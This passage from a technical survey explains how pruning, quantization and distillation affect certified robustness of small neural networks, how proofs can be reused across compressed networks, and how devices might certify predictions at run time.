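| Small, 99% removed | 2,100 | 17.3% (19.8%) | 29.5% (34.6%) |
| Large, unpruned | 2.46 million | 45.5% (58.0%) | 45.5% (58.0%) |
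| Large, 90% removed | 246,000 | 46.9% (58.9%) | 47.0% (59.1%) |
| Large, 95% removed | 123,000 | 46.1% (57.2%) | 46.2% (57.8%) |
| Large, 99% removed | 24,600 | 34.6% (42.9%) | 39.4% (47.7%) |

With up to 95% of the weights removed, HYDRA and magnitude pruning performed nearly equally, and neither reduced certified accuracy much. HYDRA was clearly better only at 99%. Its advantage was larger with MixTrain, a method that trains on linear relaxations. When 95% of the small network's weights were removed under MixTrain, certified accuracy was 38.3% with HYDRA and 24.0% with magnitude pruning.

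The table also covers sizes that suit a microcontroller, which the width experiments described earlier do not reach. At 200,000 to 250,000 weights, pruning the large network gave 5 points more certified accuracy than training the small one unpruned. At 20,000 to 25,000 weights, the pruned small network beat the pruned large one by 3.5 points. The 246,000 weights left in the large network after pruning would need about 550 KB at 8 bits each, including one bit per original position to record where they belong. This is slightly more than the flash of the Cortex-M4.

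Sehwag and colleagues also quantized the large classifier from the adversarial-training experiment, but tested its robustness only with attacks. As they cut the unpruned version from 12 bits to 6, its clean accuracy fell slightly, but its accuracy under one attack rose from 64.1% to 75.4%, probably because the attack became less effective on the coarser network.

### Computing bounds through the rounding operation

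Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, train on bounds for the integer network itself. Their method, QA-IBP, computes the centre and radius of each neuron's sum as ordinary IBP does. It then applies the integer operations to both ends of the interval:

l″ = ⌊M·l′⌋ and u″ = ⌊M·u′⌋,

where M is a scaling factor such as 1/64. Finally, it clips both ends to the range of the number format. If a sum lies between 1,300 and 1,400, for example, the scaled integer lies between 20 and 21. Neither truncation nor clipping ever reverses the order of two numbers, so the bounds stay sound.

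Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which would stop training. QA-IBP therefore rounds when it computes the bounds but treats rounding as the identity function when it computes gradients. The loss sums the amounts by which rival classes' upper bounds exceed the correct class's lower bound, so it is zero once IBP proves the input robust.

Lechner and colleagues also turned these bounds into a complete verifier that runs on a GPU. It searches by splitting the input region, and the search always ends because there are finitely many integer inputs. On images, splitting helped very little, and nearly all the benefit came from training. For a radius of four brightness levels, splitting reduced the share of undecided digits from 3.51% to 3.47%, and of undecided clothing images from 19.23% to 18.51%.

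The networks use 8 bits for weights and activations. With a limit of 20 seconds per image, certified accuracy at four brightness levels was 95.6% on digits and 59.8% on clothing. Henzinger and colleagues had earlier reached 53% and 36%, but their networks were smaller and used 6-bit arithmetic, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. The digit network's convolutional layers alone have about 3 million weights, too many for the Cortex-M7, but the clothing network has fewer than a million and would fit.

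The method did poorly on CIFAR-10, where the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, determined the outcome:

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Certified, 1 level | Certified, 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30.0% | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| 0.00005 | 39.6% | 34.1% | 20.6% |
| 0.00001 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% |

Lechner and colleagues traced the problem to clipping. The interval bounds are wider than the values they enclose, so they reach the ends of the 8-bit range even when the ordinary activations do not. Outside that range the output is constant, so the gradient is zero and the bounds stop improving. Larger networks had the same problem.

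### One loss for several networks

HYDRA and QA-IBP each prepare a network for one compressed form. Xu and Singh designed CACTUS (Compression Aware Certified Training Using network Sets) to produce one set of weights that an engineer could compress to different levels without retraining.

Ideally, training would find the best compressed network at every level and lower its worst-case loss, but there are far too many possible networks to search. CACTUS instead uses a small set C that contains the full network and one or more compressed versions:

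loss = average over C of [λ × ordinary loss + (1 − λ) × SABR loss].

SABR applies IBP to a small box around the point an attack finds. Suppose that λ = 0.75, the full network has an ordinary loss of 0.2 and a SABR loss of 0.6, and the pruned network has losses of 0.4 and 1.0. The weighted losses are 0.30 for the full network and 0.55 for the pruned one, so the CACTUS loss is their average, 0.425. Weights that work only in the full network leave the pruned network's loss high.

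For pruning, each step of the training loop runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and draw a pruning level between 25% and 75%.
2. Choose the smallest weights in the current network and set them to zero in a copy.
3. Compute both losses on the full network and on the pruned copy.
4. Average the results and update the shared weights.

A weight that survives pruning receives gradients from both the full and the pruned network. A removed weight still receives gradients from the full network, so it can grow and return to the pruned network in a later batch.

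On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this took 416 minutes on a server GPU, compared with 296 for SABR alone. Using five pruning levels per batch took 1,124 minutes and raised certified accuracy at 70% pruning by only 0.05 points.

### Worst-case weight changes in place of rounding

CACTUS handles quantization differently because rounding has no useful gradient. At each training step it looks for the most harmful small change to the weights:

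Δ* = the Δ that maximises ordinary loss + SABR loss at weights θ + Δ, with every |Δᵢ| ≤ η.

It then updates θ to lower the loss at θ + Δ*.

For example, the network from the previous section with the margin 0.35x₁ − 0.30x₂ has a smallest margin of 0.0175 at (1, 1) with ε = 0.05. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 lowers this to −0.025. Rounding to that step moves a weight by at most 0.125. With η set to this maximum, the worst weights are 0.225 and 0.425, and the smallest margin is −0.2325. The loss is 0.68 for the original weights, 0.71 for the rounded ones and 0.82 for the worst ones. Lowering the worst-case loss moves the two weights apart. At 0.60 and 0.25, for instance, the margin would stay above 0.057 however the weights were rounded at that step.

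Xu and Singh prove that this works in general. If the rounding step q is at most 2η, the loss at θ + Δ* is at least the loss of the rounded network. This is because rounding to the nearest step moves each weight by at most q/2, which is at most η, so the rounded network is one of the candidates in the maximisation. Their main text gives the stricter condition q ≤ η, but q ≤ 2η is enough for the proof.

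The theorem requires the exact maximum, but training only approximates it by gradient steps, which can miss the most harmful change just as an attack can miss an adversarial input. Even with an exact maximum, the theorem would bound a training loss without certifying anything. It also does not cover errors from rounding the activations.

The choice of η had a large effect on certified accuracy at 8/255:

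| η | Full precision | 16-bit floats | 8-bit integers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36.27% | 28.45% | 16.72% |
| 0.25 | 32.65% | 31.89% | 28.81% |
| 0.5 | 28.50% | 28.14% | 27.86% |
| 1 | 15.42% | 16.72% | 15.89% |

Xu and Singh chose 0.25. The poor 8-bit result at η = 0.1 is surprising, because an 8-bit format divides the range of the weights into 255 steps. Rounding could move a weight by more than 0.1 only if the weights spanned more than 51 units, which is very unlikely in a trained classifier. So the theorem's condition almost certainly held, yet certified accuracy fell by more than half. Either the approximate maximisation failed to find the harmful changes, or the conversion to 8 bits changed more than the weights.

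### Results at 8 bits

The main experiments use the 17-million-parameter CNN-7. This table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Radius | Format | SABR | QA-IBP, reproduced | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | full precision | 62.83% (79.21%) | 58.26% (71.25%) | 60.73% (75.78%) |
| 2/255 | 16-bit floats | 31.25% (67.18%) | – | 58.27% (74.65%) |
| 2/255 | 8-bit integers | 17.86% (68.28%) | 56.90% (64.47%) | 58.33% (71.24%) |
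| 8/255 | full precision | 35.13% (52.38%) | 22.53% (36.78%) | 32.65% (51.27%) |
| 8/255 | 16-bit floats | 12.11% (45.35%) | – | 31.89% (48.16%) |
| 8/255 | 8-bit integers | 1.12% (42.18%) | 20.75% (32.57%) | 28.81% (49.38%) |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, CACTUS gives up 2.1 points of certified accuracy at full precision but loses only 2.4 points when quantized to 8 bits, compared with 45 for SABR.

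SABR's collapse is hard to explain by rounding alone. A 16-bit float keeps 11 significant bits, so rounding to it normally changes a weight by no more than about 0.05%. Yet the switch to 16 bits halved SABR's certified accuracy at 2/255 and lowered its clean accuracy by 12 points. When Sehwag and colleagues quantized an unpruned network to 8 bits, which is coarser, clean accuracy fell by about 0.2 points.

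The collapse also did not recur in Xu and Singh's other tests. On ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, SABR certified 45.3% of CIFAR-10 images with 16-bit floats and 41.2% with 8-bit integers, and CACTUS was about 3.5 points better in both formats. On TinyImageNet at 4/255, converting to 8-bit integers lowered SABR's result by 2.2 points, after which CACTUS was 0.9 points ahead. It is therefore safer to expect a gain of a few points than the 40 points in the main table.

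The QA-IBP baseline is also uncertain. Xu and Singh call it a best-effort reproduction, and its clean accuracy of 64.5% at 8 bits is far above the 39.6% that Lechner and colleagues reached with a certifiable CIFAR-10 network. The two networks differ in architecture and training radius, and they may also differ in how they handle clipping, the source of the original method's trouble.

Xu and Singh certified the networks with α,β-CROWN on a server GPU. That verifier computes bounds in real-valued arithmetic, and they describe no encoding of integer accumulation, truncation or clipping, so their 8-bit certificates appear to cover rounded weights in real arithmetic. QA-IBP, designed by Lechner and colleagues, also models the integer operations. An engineer who deployed a CACTUS network in integer form would still need a proof for that form. The bit-vector solvers from the previous section might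 provide one, but they have so far handled much smaller networks.

### Results after pruning

For pruning, Xu and Singh tested two rules that CACTUS had not used in training. One removes whole structures such as filters across the network, and the other removes the smallest weights in each layer. They also reproduced HYDRA and NRSLoss, the stability penalty described earlier, each with its own way of choosing weights. The figures are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

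| Radius | Pruning | SABR | HYDRA | NRSLoss | CACTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | none | 62.83% | 61.45% | 61.26% | 61.90% |
| 2/255 | 50% of weights | 58.08% | 62.16% | 61.24% | 63.16% |
| 2/255 | 70% of weights | 57.27% | 61.29% | 61.88% | 64.74% |
| 2/255 | 70% of structures | 54.92% | – | – | 61.63% |
| 8/255 | none | 35.13% | 29.12% | 30.44% | 34.76% |
| 8/255 | 50% of weights | 34.52% | 31.27% | 30.48% | 34.74% |
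| 8/255 | 70% of weights | 31.73% | 26.31% | 30.56% | 32.46% |
| 8/255 | 70% of structures | 22.38% | – | – | 30.41% |

With 70% of its weights removed, the CACTUS network at 2/255 has certified accuracy 2.8 points higher than before pruning, and its clean accuracy rises from 78.3% to 79.3%. This fits the earlier finding that pruning can improve networks with certified training. At 8/255, CACTUS's lead over SABR after the same pruning is 0.73 points, less than the standard deviation of about 1.1 points over three runs. Its 8-point lead after structured pruning is much more convincing.

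The older methods can probably do better than these baselines suggest. Xu and Singh started HYDRA and NRSLoss from a SABR network. Without any pruning, HYDRA should roughly preserve that network, but its certified accuracy at 8/255 was 6 points lower and its clean accuracy 7 points lower, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have done damage. They also don't describe fine-tuning the SABR network after pruning, whereas Sehwag and colleagues fine-tuned after magnitude pruning and lost no certified accuracy at 90% pruning. CACTUS is therefore most useful if a device has to switch between compression levels without retraining.

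At higher sparsity, the appendix reports a steady lead for CACTUS but low accuracy for both methods:

| Weights removed | SABR, 2/255 | CACTUS, 2/255 | SABR, 8/255 | CACTUS, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32.45% | 35.23% | 18.67% | 22.34% |
| 95% | 26.78% | 29.56% | 12.89% | 16.78% |
| 99% | 15.67% | 18.45% | 5.67% | 8.45% |

Four of the six gains are exactly 2.78 points, which would be very unlikely if they were measured separately. Another table in the appendix lists 34.52% as SABR's certified accuracy without pruning, but the main results give the same figure for 50% pruning. These results need independent confirmation.

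If they are right, they argue against starting from CNN-7 for a microcontroller. Removing 70% of its weights leaves about 5.2 million, more than twice what the Cortex-M7 can store at 8 bits each. Removing 99% leaves 172,000, with a certified accuracy of 18.45% at 2/255. The unpruned small network of Sehwag and colleagues has 210,000 weights and certified 42.0% with an older training method and a weaker verifier. (CACTUS did not train on pruning levels above 75%, so it was far outside its intended range here.)

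Most embedded networks would need both pruning and quantization. Xu and Singh trained one network for both. At a perturbation size of 8/255, it certified 31.20% of images after 70% pruning and 27.51% after quantization to 8 bits. They report no result with both applied at once.

### Distilling a certified network into a smaller one

Knowledge distillation trains a small network, the student, to match the class probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019), Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues found that small students can inherit much of a teacher's robustness to attacks, sometimes even when trained only on clean images. *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student trained with its method is at least as certifiably robust as the teacher.

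There is little evidence that distillation produces small networks with deterministic certificates. *On the Feasibility of Compressing Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Vaishnavi, Krish et al., 2022) examines whether ordinary distillation is enough, but describes its findings as preliminary. *Accelerating Certified Robustness Training via Knowledge Transfer* (Vaishnavi et al.) uses a teacher for a different goal, making certified training about eight times faster.

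Two recent distillation methods improve deterministic certificates, but neither shrinks the network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, both give the student its teacher's architecture. Melis and colleagues' student reached 65.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Its teacher had only adversarial training, and the verifier could not certify the teacher on any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image. The student's certificates therefore depend on the IBP term in its own loss.

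Melis and colleagues also tested ordinary distillation on clean images, without an IBP term. At 2/255, accuracy under attack fell from 72.4% for the teacher to 30.7% for the student, and at 8/255 it fell from 42.5% to 0.5%. These results are much less encouraging than those of Goldblum and colleagues, and suggest that a smaller student would need both adversarial examples and its own certified loss.

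## Carrying a proof from one network to another

A CACTUS network can run at several compression levels, but each level computes a different function and needs its own certificates. Comparing three pruning levels in two number formats on 1,000 test inputs requires 6,000 proofs. Researchers have tried to reduce this work by replacing the network with a smaller one during verification, so that each proof takes less time. They have also tried reusing the proof for one network when verifying a compressed version of it.

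### Merging neurons for the proof

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, build a smaller network whose output is never below the original's. If the smaller network's output stays under a limit throughout a region, so does the original's. For robustness, the output is another class's score minus the predicted class's score, and the limit is zero.

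Suppose a and b are the outputs of earlier ReLUs, both between 0 and 1, and the network ends with

- h₁ = max(0, 4a − b) and h₂ = max(0, 2a − 3b)
- output = 2h₁ + h₂

Merging replaces h₁ and h₂ with one neuron. It takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and adds the outgoing weights, which gives 3 × max(0, 4a − b). Since a and b are never negative, the merged neuron is at least as large as h₁ and h₂, so merging never lowers the output. The maximum is 12, compared with 10 for the original, both at (1, 0). The verifier can therefore prove that the merged network's output stays below 13, and the proof also holds for the original. With a limit of 11, the verifier returns (1, 0) as a counterexample, but the original gives only 10 there. The method then splits a merged neuron and tries again.

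Taking the larger weight is safe only if raising the neuron's value never lowers the output. In practice, a neuron often raises the output along one path and lowers it along another. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each neuron with up to four copies, each of which affects the output in only one direction. This leaves the function unchanged but turns the 300 hidden neurons of a collision-avoidance network into as many as 1,200. Merging as far as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each of the six hidden layers, or 24 in total. If refinement undoes every merge, any remaining counterexample is real.

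They tested the method on those networks with Marabou as the underlying verifier and a limit of 20 hours per query. The median times cover only the queries that both versions solved. The network sizes include input and output nodes, and the original has 310 nodes in total.

| Queries | Solved by Marabou alone | Solved with merging | Median time alone | Median time with merging | Average final size |
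|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 safety properties | 35 | 58 | 63,671 s | 1,045 s | 385 nodes |
| 900 robustness queries | 893 | 805 | 15.07 s | 0.026 s | 104 nodes |

For the safety properties, the final networks were larger on average than the original but still much faster to verify. For robustness, merging was usually much faster, but it failed on 88 queries that Marabou solved alone, and it solved none that Marabou could not. The speedup also matters less now for networks of this size, since the best current verifiers settle the standard collision-avoidance properties quickly without merging.

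### Removing stable neurons and bounding similar ones

Merging in this way loses precision, but a verifier can remove stable neurons without any loss. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (Zhong, Wang and Khoo, 2023) deletes the neurons that are always off within the perturbation region. The always-on neurons in a layer act as linear functions, so the method combines them into as many new neurons as the next layer has. It starts at the last hidden layer, where the next layer is the small output layer.

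The two-neuron network with margin c − h₁ − h₂ shows how this works. In the box with centre (1, 0) and radius 0.4, both neurons are always on and h₁ + h₂ = 2x₁. One neuron, m = max(0, 2.8 − 2x₁), can replace them, and the margin becomes c − 2.8 + m. Because x₁ is at most 1.4, 2.8 − 2x₁ is never negative, so the reduced network has exactly the same margin inside the box. IBP can now prove robustness for every c above 2.8, whereas on the original network it needed c above 3.6.

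Across 12 image classifiers, the reduced networks had 10.6 times fewer neurons on average. α,β-CROWN ran 1.52 times faster on them and proved 346 of 359 properties, up from 335 on the original networks. The smallest classifier shrank from 1,536 neurons to about 990, and verification ran 1.12 times faster. The largest, with 286,820 neurons, shrank by a factor of 40, and verification ran 2.5 times faster. One likely reason for the modest speed-ups is that α,β-CROWN never splits on stable neurons, so removing them makes each case faster to check but doesn't reduce the number of cases.

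*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) also removes neurons whose outputs vary only slightly within the region. Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.50, 0.52] and [0.49, 0.51], and feed the next neuron with weights 2 and −1. Together they contribute between 0.49 and 0.55. The method deletes both and adds the interval [0.49, 0.55] to the next neuron's bias, which covers every value they could have contributed. It starts with a very small network and keeps more neurons only if the proof fails.

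On digit classifiers with two to six layers of 256 neurons, 5% to 15% of the neurons remained at ε = 0.01, and the proofs still succeeded for all 100 images. An earlier method, *DeepAbstract* (2020), merges neurons that behave alike on a dataset, but Ladner and Althoff report that 80% to 90% of the neurons remain when it has to give formal error bounds. Their own method removes fewer neurons as the radius grows. A network with six layers of 200 ReLUs kept 29% of its neurons at ε = 0.001 and 56% at ε = 0.005, a radius of little more than one brightness level.

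These reduced networks are not deployed on the device, because each is valid only for one perturbation region and may compute something quite different outside it. Reduction therefore saves no flash, and its certificate applies to the original network. Pruning changes the deployed network for all inputs and saves flash, but it provides no bound on how far the outputs move.

### Bounding the change in the margin

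The simplest way to carry a certificate over to a compressed network is to bound how much compression can change the margin. If the original margin is at least 0.8 everywhere in the region, and compression changes it by at most 0.5 there, the compressed network's margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The compressed network is therefore certified without a separate robustness proof.

The two-neuron network gives these numbers with c = 3.8 and a box of radius 0.5 around (1, 0). The original margin is 3.8 − 2x₁, which is at least 0.8 because x₁ is at most 1.5. Pruning x₂ from the second neuron changes the margin to 3.8 − 2x₁ − x₂. The two margins differ by at most 0.5 because x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the pruned margin is at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The bound is exact here because the pruned margin equals 0.3 at (1.5, 0.5).

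The 0.5 must bound the change in the margin. If it bounds each score separately, the predicted class's score could fall by 0.5 while another class's score rises by 0.5, and the guaranteed margin would be −0.2. A negative guaranteed margin doesn't mean the compressed network is unsafe, because the smallest margin and the largest change may occur at different inputs.

The verifier also has to analyse the two networks together. In the example, the original network's margin ranges from 0.8 to 2.8 and the pruned network's from 0.3 to 3.3. Subtracting these intervals allows a change of up to 2.5, five times the true maximum, because it treats the two margins as independent although both networks receive the same x₁. The zonotope bounds of Debbas and colleagues preserve this dependence, but they loosen quickly as the radius grows, so the approach looks most useful at small radii.

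An engineer who plans to carry a proof to another network should store the proved margin with each certificate. Branch and bound normally stops as soon as the lower bound passes zero, so the stored margin may be 0.01 even if the true minimum margin is 0.8. Proving a larger margin takes longer the first time but leaves room for compression later.

### Proof templates

*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) reuses the part of a proof that covers a network's later layers. Its tool, FANC, looks for a template, which is a large box of values at an intermediate layer that the remaining layers always classify correctly. If an input region's bounds at that layer fit inside the template, the region needs no further computation.

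In an example from the paper, the first layer computes 5x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₁ − 5x₂, and the template allows [0.5, 3.5] for the first value and [−2, 1] for the second. An input region with x₁ in [0, 0.1] and x₂ in [0.3, 0.4] gives [1.5, 2.5] and [−2, −1], so both ranges fit the template. Suppose compression changes the second function to 5x₁ − 6x₂. Its range becomes [−2.4, −1.3], which no longer fits, so FANC has to widen the template.

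For each compressed network, the procedure is:

1. Run the original and compressed networks on the unperturbed input, and widen the template in the dimensions where they differ most.
2. Propagate the template through the compressed network's remaining layers to check that it still guarantees the correct class.
3. Propagate each input region up to the template's layer and test whether it fits inside.
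4. If it doesn't fit, finish the proof in the ordinary way.

The widening is a guess, but the second step proves the widened template on the compressed network, so the certificates are sound. Ugare and colleagues also measure how far apart the two networks' layer outputs are on sample inputs. That distance helps predict whether a template will transfer, but it does not bound the difference over a whole region, so it cannot serve as a proof by itself.

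Templates save time only when many regions share one. To cover every position of a 2 × 2 patch on a digit image, a verifier has to check 729 regions. In a seven-layer network with layers that take equally long to compute, that takes 729 × 7 = 5,103 layer computations without a template. If all the regions fit one template at layer 3, it takes 729 × 3 layer computations, plus four to check the template, for a total of 2,191. For a single ℓ∞ box, the usual query in this field, both methods take seven.

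Ugare and colleagues compared FANC with DeepZ, an incomplete verifier based on zonotopes, by proving the same properties with both. For networks quantized to 16-bit floats, 16-bit integers or 8-bit integers, FANC's median speed-up over DeepZ was 1.55x and its largest was 4.1x. For networks with 10% to 90% of their weights pruned, the median was 1.48x and the largest was 2.8x.

### Reusing the search tree

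For complete verifiers, the reusable part of a proof is the list of splits. IVAN, the tool from *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023), saves the tree of cases from the original network's proof and starts the compressed network's proof from that tree's final cases. It recomputes the bound for every case with the new weights and splits any case that fails, so the result is a complete proof for the compressed network.

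When branch and bound verified the two-neuron network with c = 2.1, it bounded five problems: the whole box, two halves and two parts of one half. Three of these were final cases, so verifying a compressed version of the network would start with those three. A tree with n final cases has 2n − 1 problems, so skipping the problems that aren't final cases can save at most half of the bounds, plus the time spent choosing splits.

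Larger savings come from improving the tree. IVAN removes splits that barely raised the bound and prioritizes those that worked well. In the paper's example, the original proof needed nine bounds. Reusing the final cases reduced this to five, and also removing poor splits reduced it to three.

The average speed-up was 2.4 on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers and 3.8 on the collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43. Both networks must have the same architecture, because the saved splits refer to particular ReLUs. IVAN can therefore handle quantized weights or unstructured pruning, but not the removal of whole neurons.

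Later tools reuse work across queries on the same network. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) caches the final cases in a similar way, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) stores combinations of on/off states that earlier searches ruled out. After compression, a verifier would have to rule out these combinations again, because the earlier proofs depend on the weights.

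### When reuse saves time

Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, studied when templates are worth using. They tested many queries on one network at a time, so their results bear only indirectly on transfer between networks. Their cost model can be written as

speed-up = 1 / (1 + overhead − ρ(L − k)/L),

where L is the number of layers, k is the template's layer and ρ is the share of queries that fit a template. The overhead is the time for building and checking templates, as a share of the ordinary verification time. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and an overhead of 10%, the speed-up is 1.56 if 80% of queries fit. If only 10% fit, verification becomes about 4% slower. The break-even point is 17.5%.

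Their main experiment used 750,000 queries per network. In each query, an attacker can change a limited number of pixels by any amount. They compared their own tool, FastCert, with a fixed policy from earlier work that uses one template at layers 2 and 3. FastCert first runs 200 trial queries per image, then chooses the layers and templates or decides to use no templates. The table shows some of the results with DeepZ. Speed-ups are relative to verification without templates, so a value below 1 is a slowdown.

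| Dataset and training | Fit, fixed policy | Speed-up, fixed policy | Fit, FastCert | Speed-up, FastCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, certified against patches | 87.0% | 1.91 | 98.6% | 2.10 |
| Digits, ordinary | 56.0% | 1.21 | 90.2% | 1.34 |
| Digits, adversarial | 0.5% | 0.91 | 88.7% | 1.17 |
| CIFAR-10, certified against patches | 46.3% | 1.31 | 68.4% | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0% | 0.92 | 10.2% | 1.05 |
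| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.99 |

Across the tests, the fixed policy made verification up to 1.91 times faster where templates fitted and up to 14% slower where they didn't. FastCert was 1.13 times faster than the fixed policy on average and limited the average slowdown in the unfavourable cases to 1.6%.

Das and colleagues attribute much of the variation to neuron stability. A template has to contain the bounds of every query it covers, so a neuron that is unstable in any of those queries is also unstable in the template. If different queries make different neurons unstable, a template that covers them all has too many unstable neurons for the verifier to prove it. Certified training usually reduces this problem, so templates tend to work better on networks trained this way.

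Reusing proofs often saves little time on a compact network. Even without templates, each query in these experiments took only about 4 to 12 milliseconds, on networks with 1,400 to 8,448 neurons. Unless there are thousands of queries, rerunning such proofs takes less work than storing the old ones and maintaining the software to reuse them.

A fresh proof is also better when compression makes the network much easier to verify. Marabou proved about 30 times as many cases on Baninajjar and colleagues' sparse digit classifier as on the original network, so very few of those proofs could have been carried over.

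Reusing a proof can save more time when the original network is quick to verify and the compressed one is slow, as can happen with integer networks. For example, verifying the 8-bit classifier of Giacobbe and colleagues took hours per image, far longer than verifying its real-valued original. A difference bound that covers rounding and clipping could replace the slow proof wherever the original margin is large enough. The faster encoding by Henzinger and colleagues reduces this advantage for small classifiers.

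## Certifying predictions on the device while it runs

An engineer can run all the proofs described so far on a server before releasing the device. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) call this offline certification in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*. Offline certification gives a certified accuracy on a test set, but it doesn't certify the prediction for the next camera frame or sensor reading, which will almost never match a test input exactly. In online certification, the device tries to certify its prediction for each new input as it arrives.

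For a network with few inputs, an engineer can sometimes avoid certifying predictions on the device by proving before release that a property holds for every input in chosen ranges, as researchers do for the collision-avoidance networks. Networks that process images have too many inputs for this approach.

A run-time certificate protects against tampering because distance is symmetric. If an attacker changes an input by at most ε and the device certifies the altered version at radius ε, the original input lies inside the certified region, so the network gives it the same class. The certificate doesn't detect tampering, but it shows that no change of at most ε affected the prediction.

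### Stable but wrong predictions

A certified prediction can still be wrong, as the always-frog network showed. Certified accuracy excludes wrong predictions by checking them against the test labels, but new inputs on a device have no labels.

How often a certified prediction is wrong depends on the network. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) certified 95.74% of the test images for a digit classifier. 95.40% were both certified and correctly classified, so about one certified prediction in 280 was wrong. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the figures were 46.12% and 35.95%, so 22% of the certified predictions were wrong.

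### What to do without a certificate

When certification fails, the prediction may still be robust, but the device can't prove it, so the system needs a fallback. Lorenz and colleagues describe two kinds. One always gives an answer, possibly a worse one, by using a simpler and more robust model, hand-written rules or a constant output. The other delays or withholds the answer: a vehicle stops, a login system refuses access, a person decides, or a slower and more precise verifier tries again.

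If certification fails on a share a of inputs, the average quality of the system's answers is

(1 − a) × quality of the model + a × quality of the fallback.

With a model that is right 95% of the time and a fallback that is right 80% of the time, the system is right 93.5% of the time at a = 0.1 but only 81.5% at a = 0.9. (This assumes that the model is equally accurate on certified and uncertified inputs.)

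The average cost is

cost of the model and its check + a × cost of the fallback.

If the model and a quick check together take 1 ms, and a slower verifier takes 100 ms on the 20% of inputs that fail the check, the average is 21 ms. A control loop with a fixed deadline still has to allow 101 ms. Lorenz and colleagues show that an adversary can trigger the fallback, so its capacity shouldn't be based on the failure rate seen in testing.

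### How much computation each method needs

*Evaluating the Energy Efficiency of NPU-Accelerated Machine Learning Inference on Embedded Microcontrollers* (2025) puts the typical time limit for real-time predictions at a few to several hundred milliseconds. The table estimates how long each method would take on the 13,305-parameter collision-avoidance network, assuming the 432 million operations per second that Lê and colleagues give for the Cortex-M7. Real programs would be slower, partly because they also have to fetch the weights from memory.

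| Task | Multiply-adds | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prediction | 13,000 | 0.06 ms |
| Lipschitz test, after the prediction | none, with four stored thresholds | under 0.001 ms |
| IBP | 26,000 | 0.12 ms |
| Linear relaxation | about 2.7 million | 12 ms |
| Randomized smoothing, 1,000 passes | 13 million | 60 ms |
| Randomized smoothing, 100,000 passes | 1.3 billion | 6 s |
| Branch and bound | no useful upper limit | no useful upper limit |

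IBP takes two passes, and the second uses the absolute values of the weights. The program can drop each weight's sign when reading it, so the device doesn't have to store a second copy of the weights. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) counts four passes, because it computes the lower and upper bounds separately, each with one pass for the positive weights and one for the negative weights. Either version is fast enough, but IBP seldom certifies anything unless training kept the network's bounds tight.

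Linear relaxation takes about 200 times as much computation as a prediction, mostly because it multiplies 50 × 50 matrices to bound the later hidden layers. On a network this small, it takes 12 ms, which would still meet many deadlines. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) consider relaxation too slow even for soft real-time systems, which can tolerate an occasional late answer, but they seem to have larger networks in mind.

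Branch and bound can take a very long time, because the number of cases can grow exponentially. A device could stop the search at its deadline and treat the input as uncertified. That would be sound, but the fallback rate would depend on how many searches finish in time. Run-time checks of a controller's future behaviour have a similar problem. In *Case Study* (2024), a robot computes which states its neural controller could lead to. Looking further ahead lets the robot react to obstacles earlier, but the computation may take too long for real-time use.

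### Deriving the Lipschitz test

If the margin changes by at most K per unit of change in the input, a margin of m guarantees robustness up to a radius of m/K. An engineer can compute such a K from the weights before release, using the ℓ2 norm and the spectral norm ‖W‖ of each weight matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector.

Suppose two inputs are a distance δ apart.

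1. After the first layer's weights, they are at most ‖W₁‖δ apart. The biases cancel because they are the same for both inputs.
2. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so this limit still holds after the activation.
3. Each later hidden layer multiplies the limit by its own spectral norm.
4. The margin between classes A and B depends on the difference between their rows of last-layer weights, w_A − w_B. It changes by at most the length of that difference times the change in the last hidden layer.

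For a network with n layers of weights, the margin constant is therefore

K = ‖w_A − w_B‖ × ‖Wₙ₋₁‖ × … × ‖W₁‖.

Prediction A is robust at radius ε if its margin over each rival class is greater than Kε, using that class's value of K. With a margin of 1.5 and K = 3, the test certifies ε = 0.4, because the margin can fall by at most 1.2. It doesn't certify ε = 0.6, because that limit rises to 1.8.

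Ten classes form 45 pairs, so there are 45 constants, which take 180 bytes as 32-bit numbers. If ε is fixed, the engineer can store Kε instead of K, and the device then needs only nine subtractions and nine comparisons per prediction.

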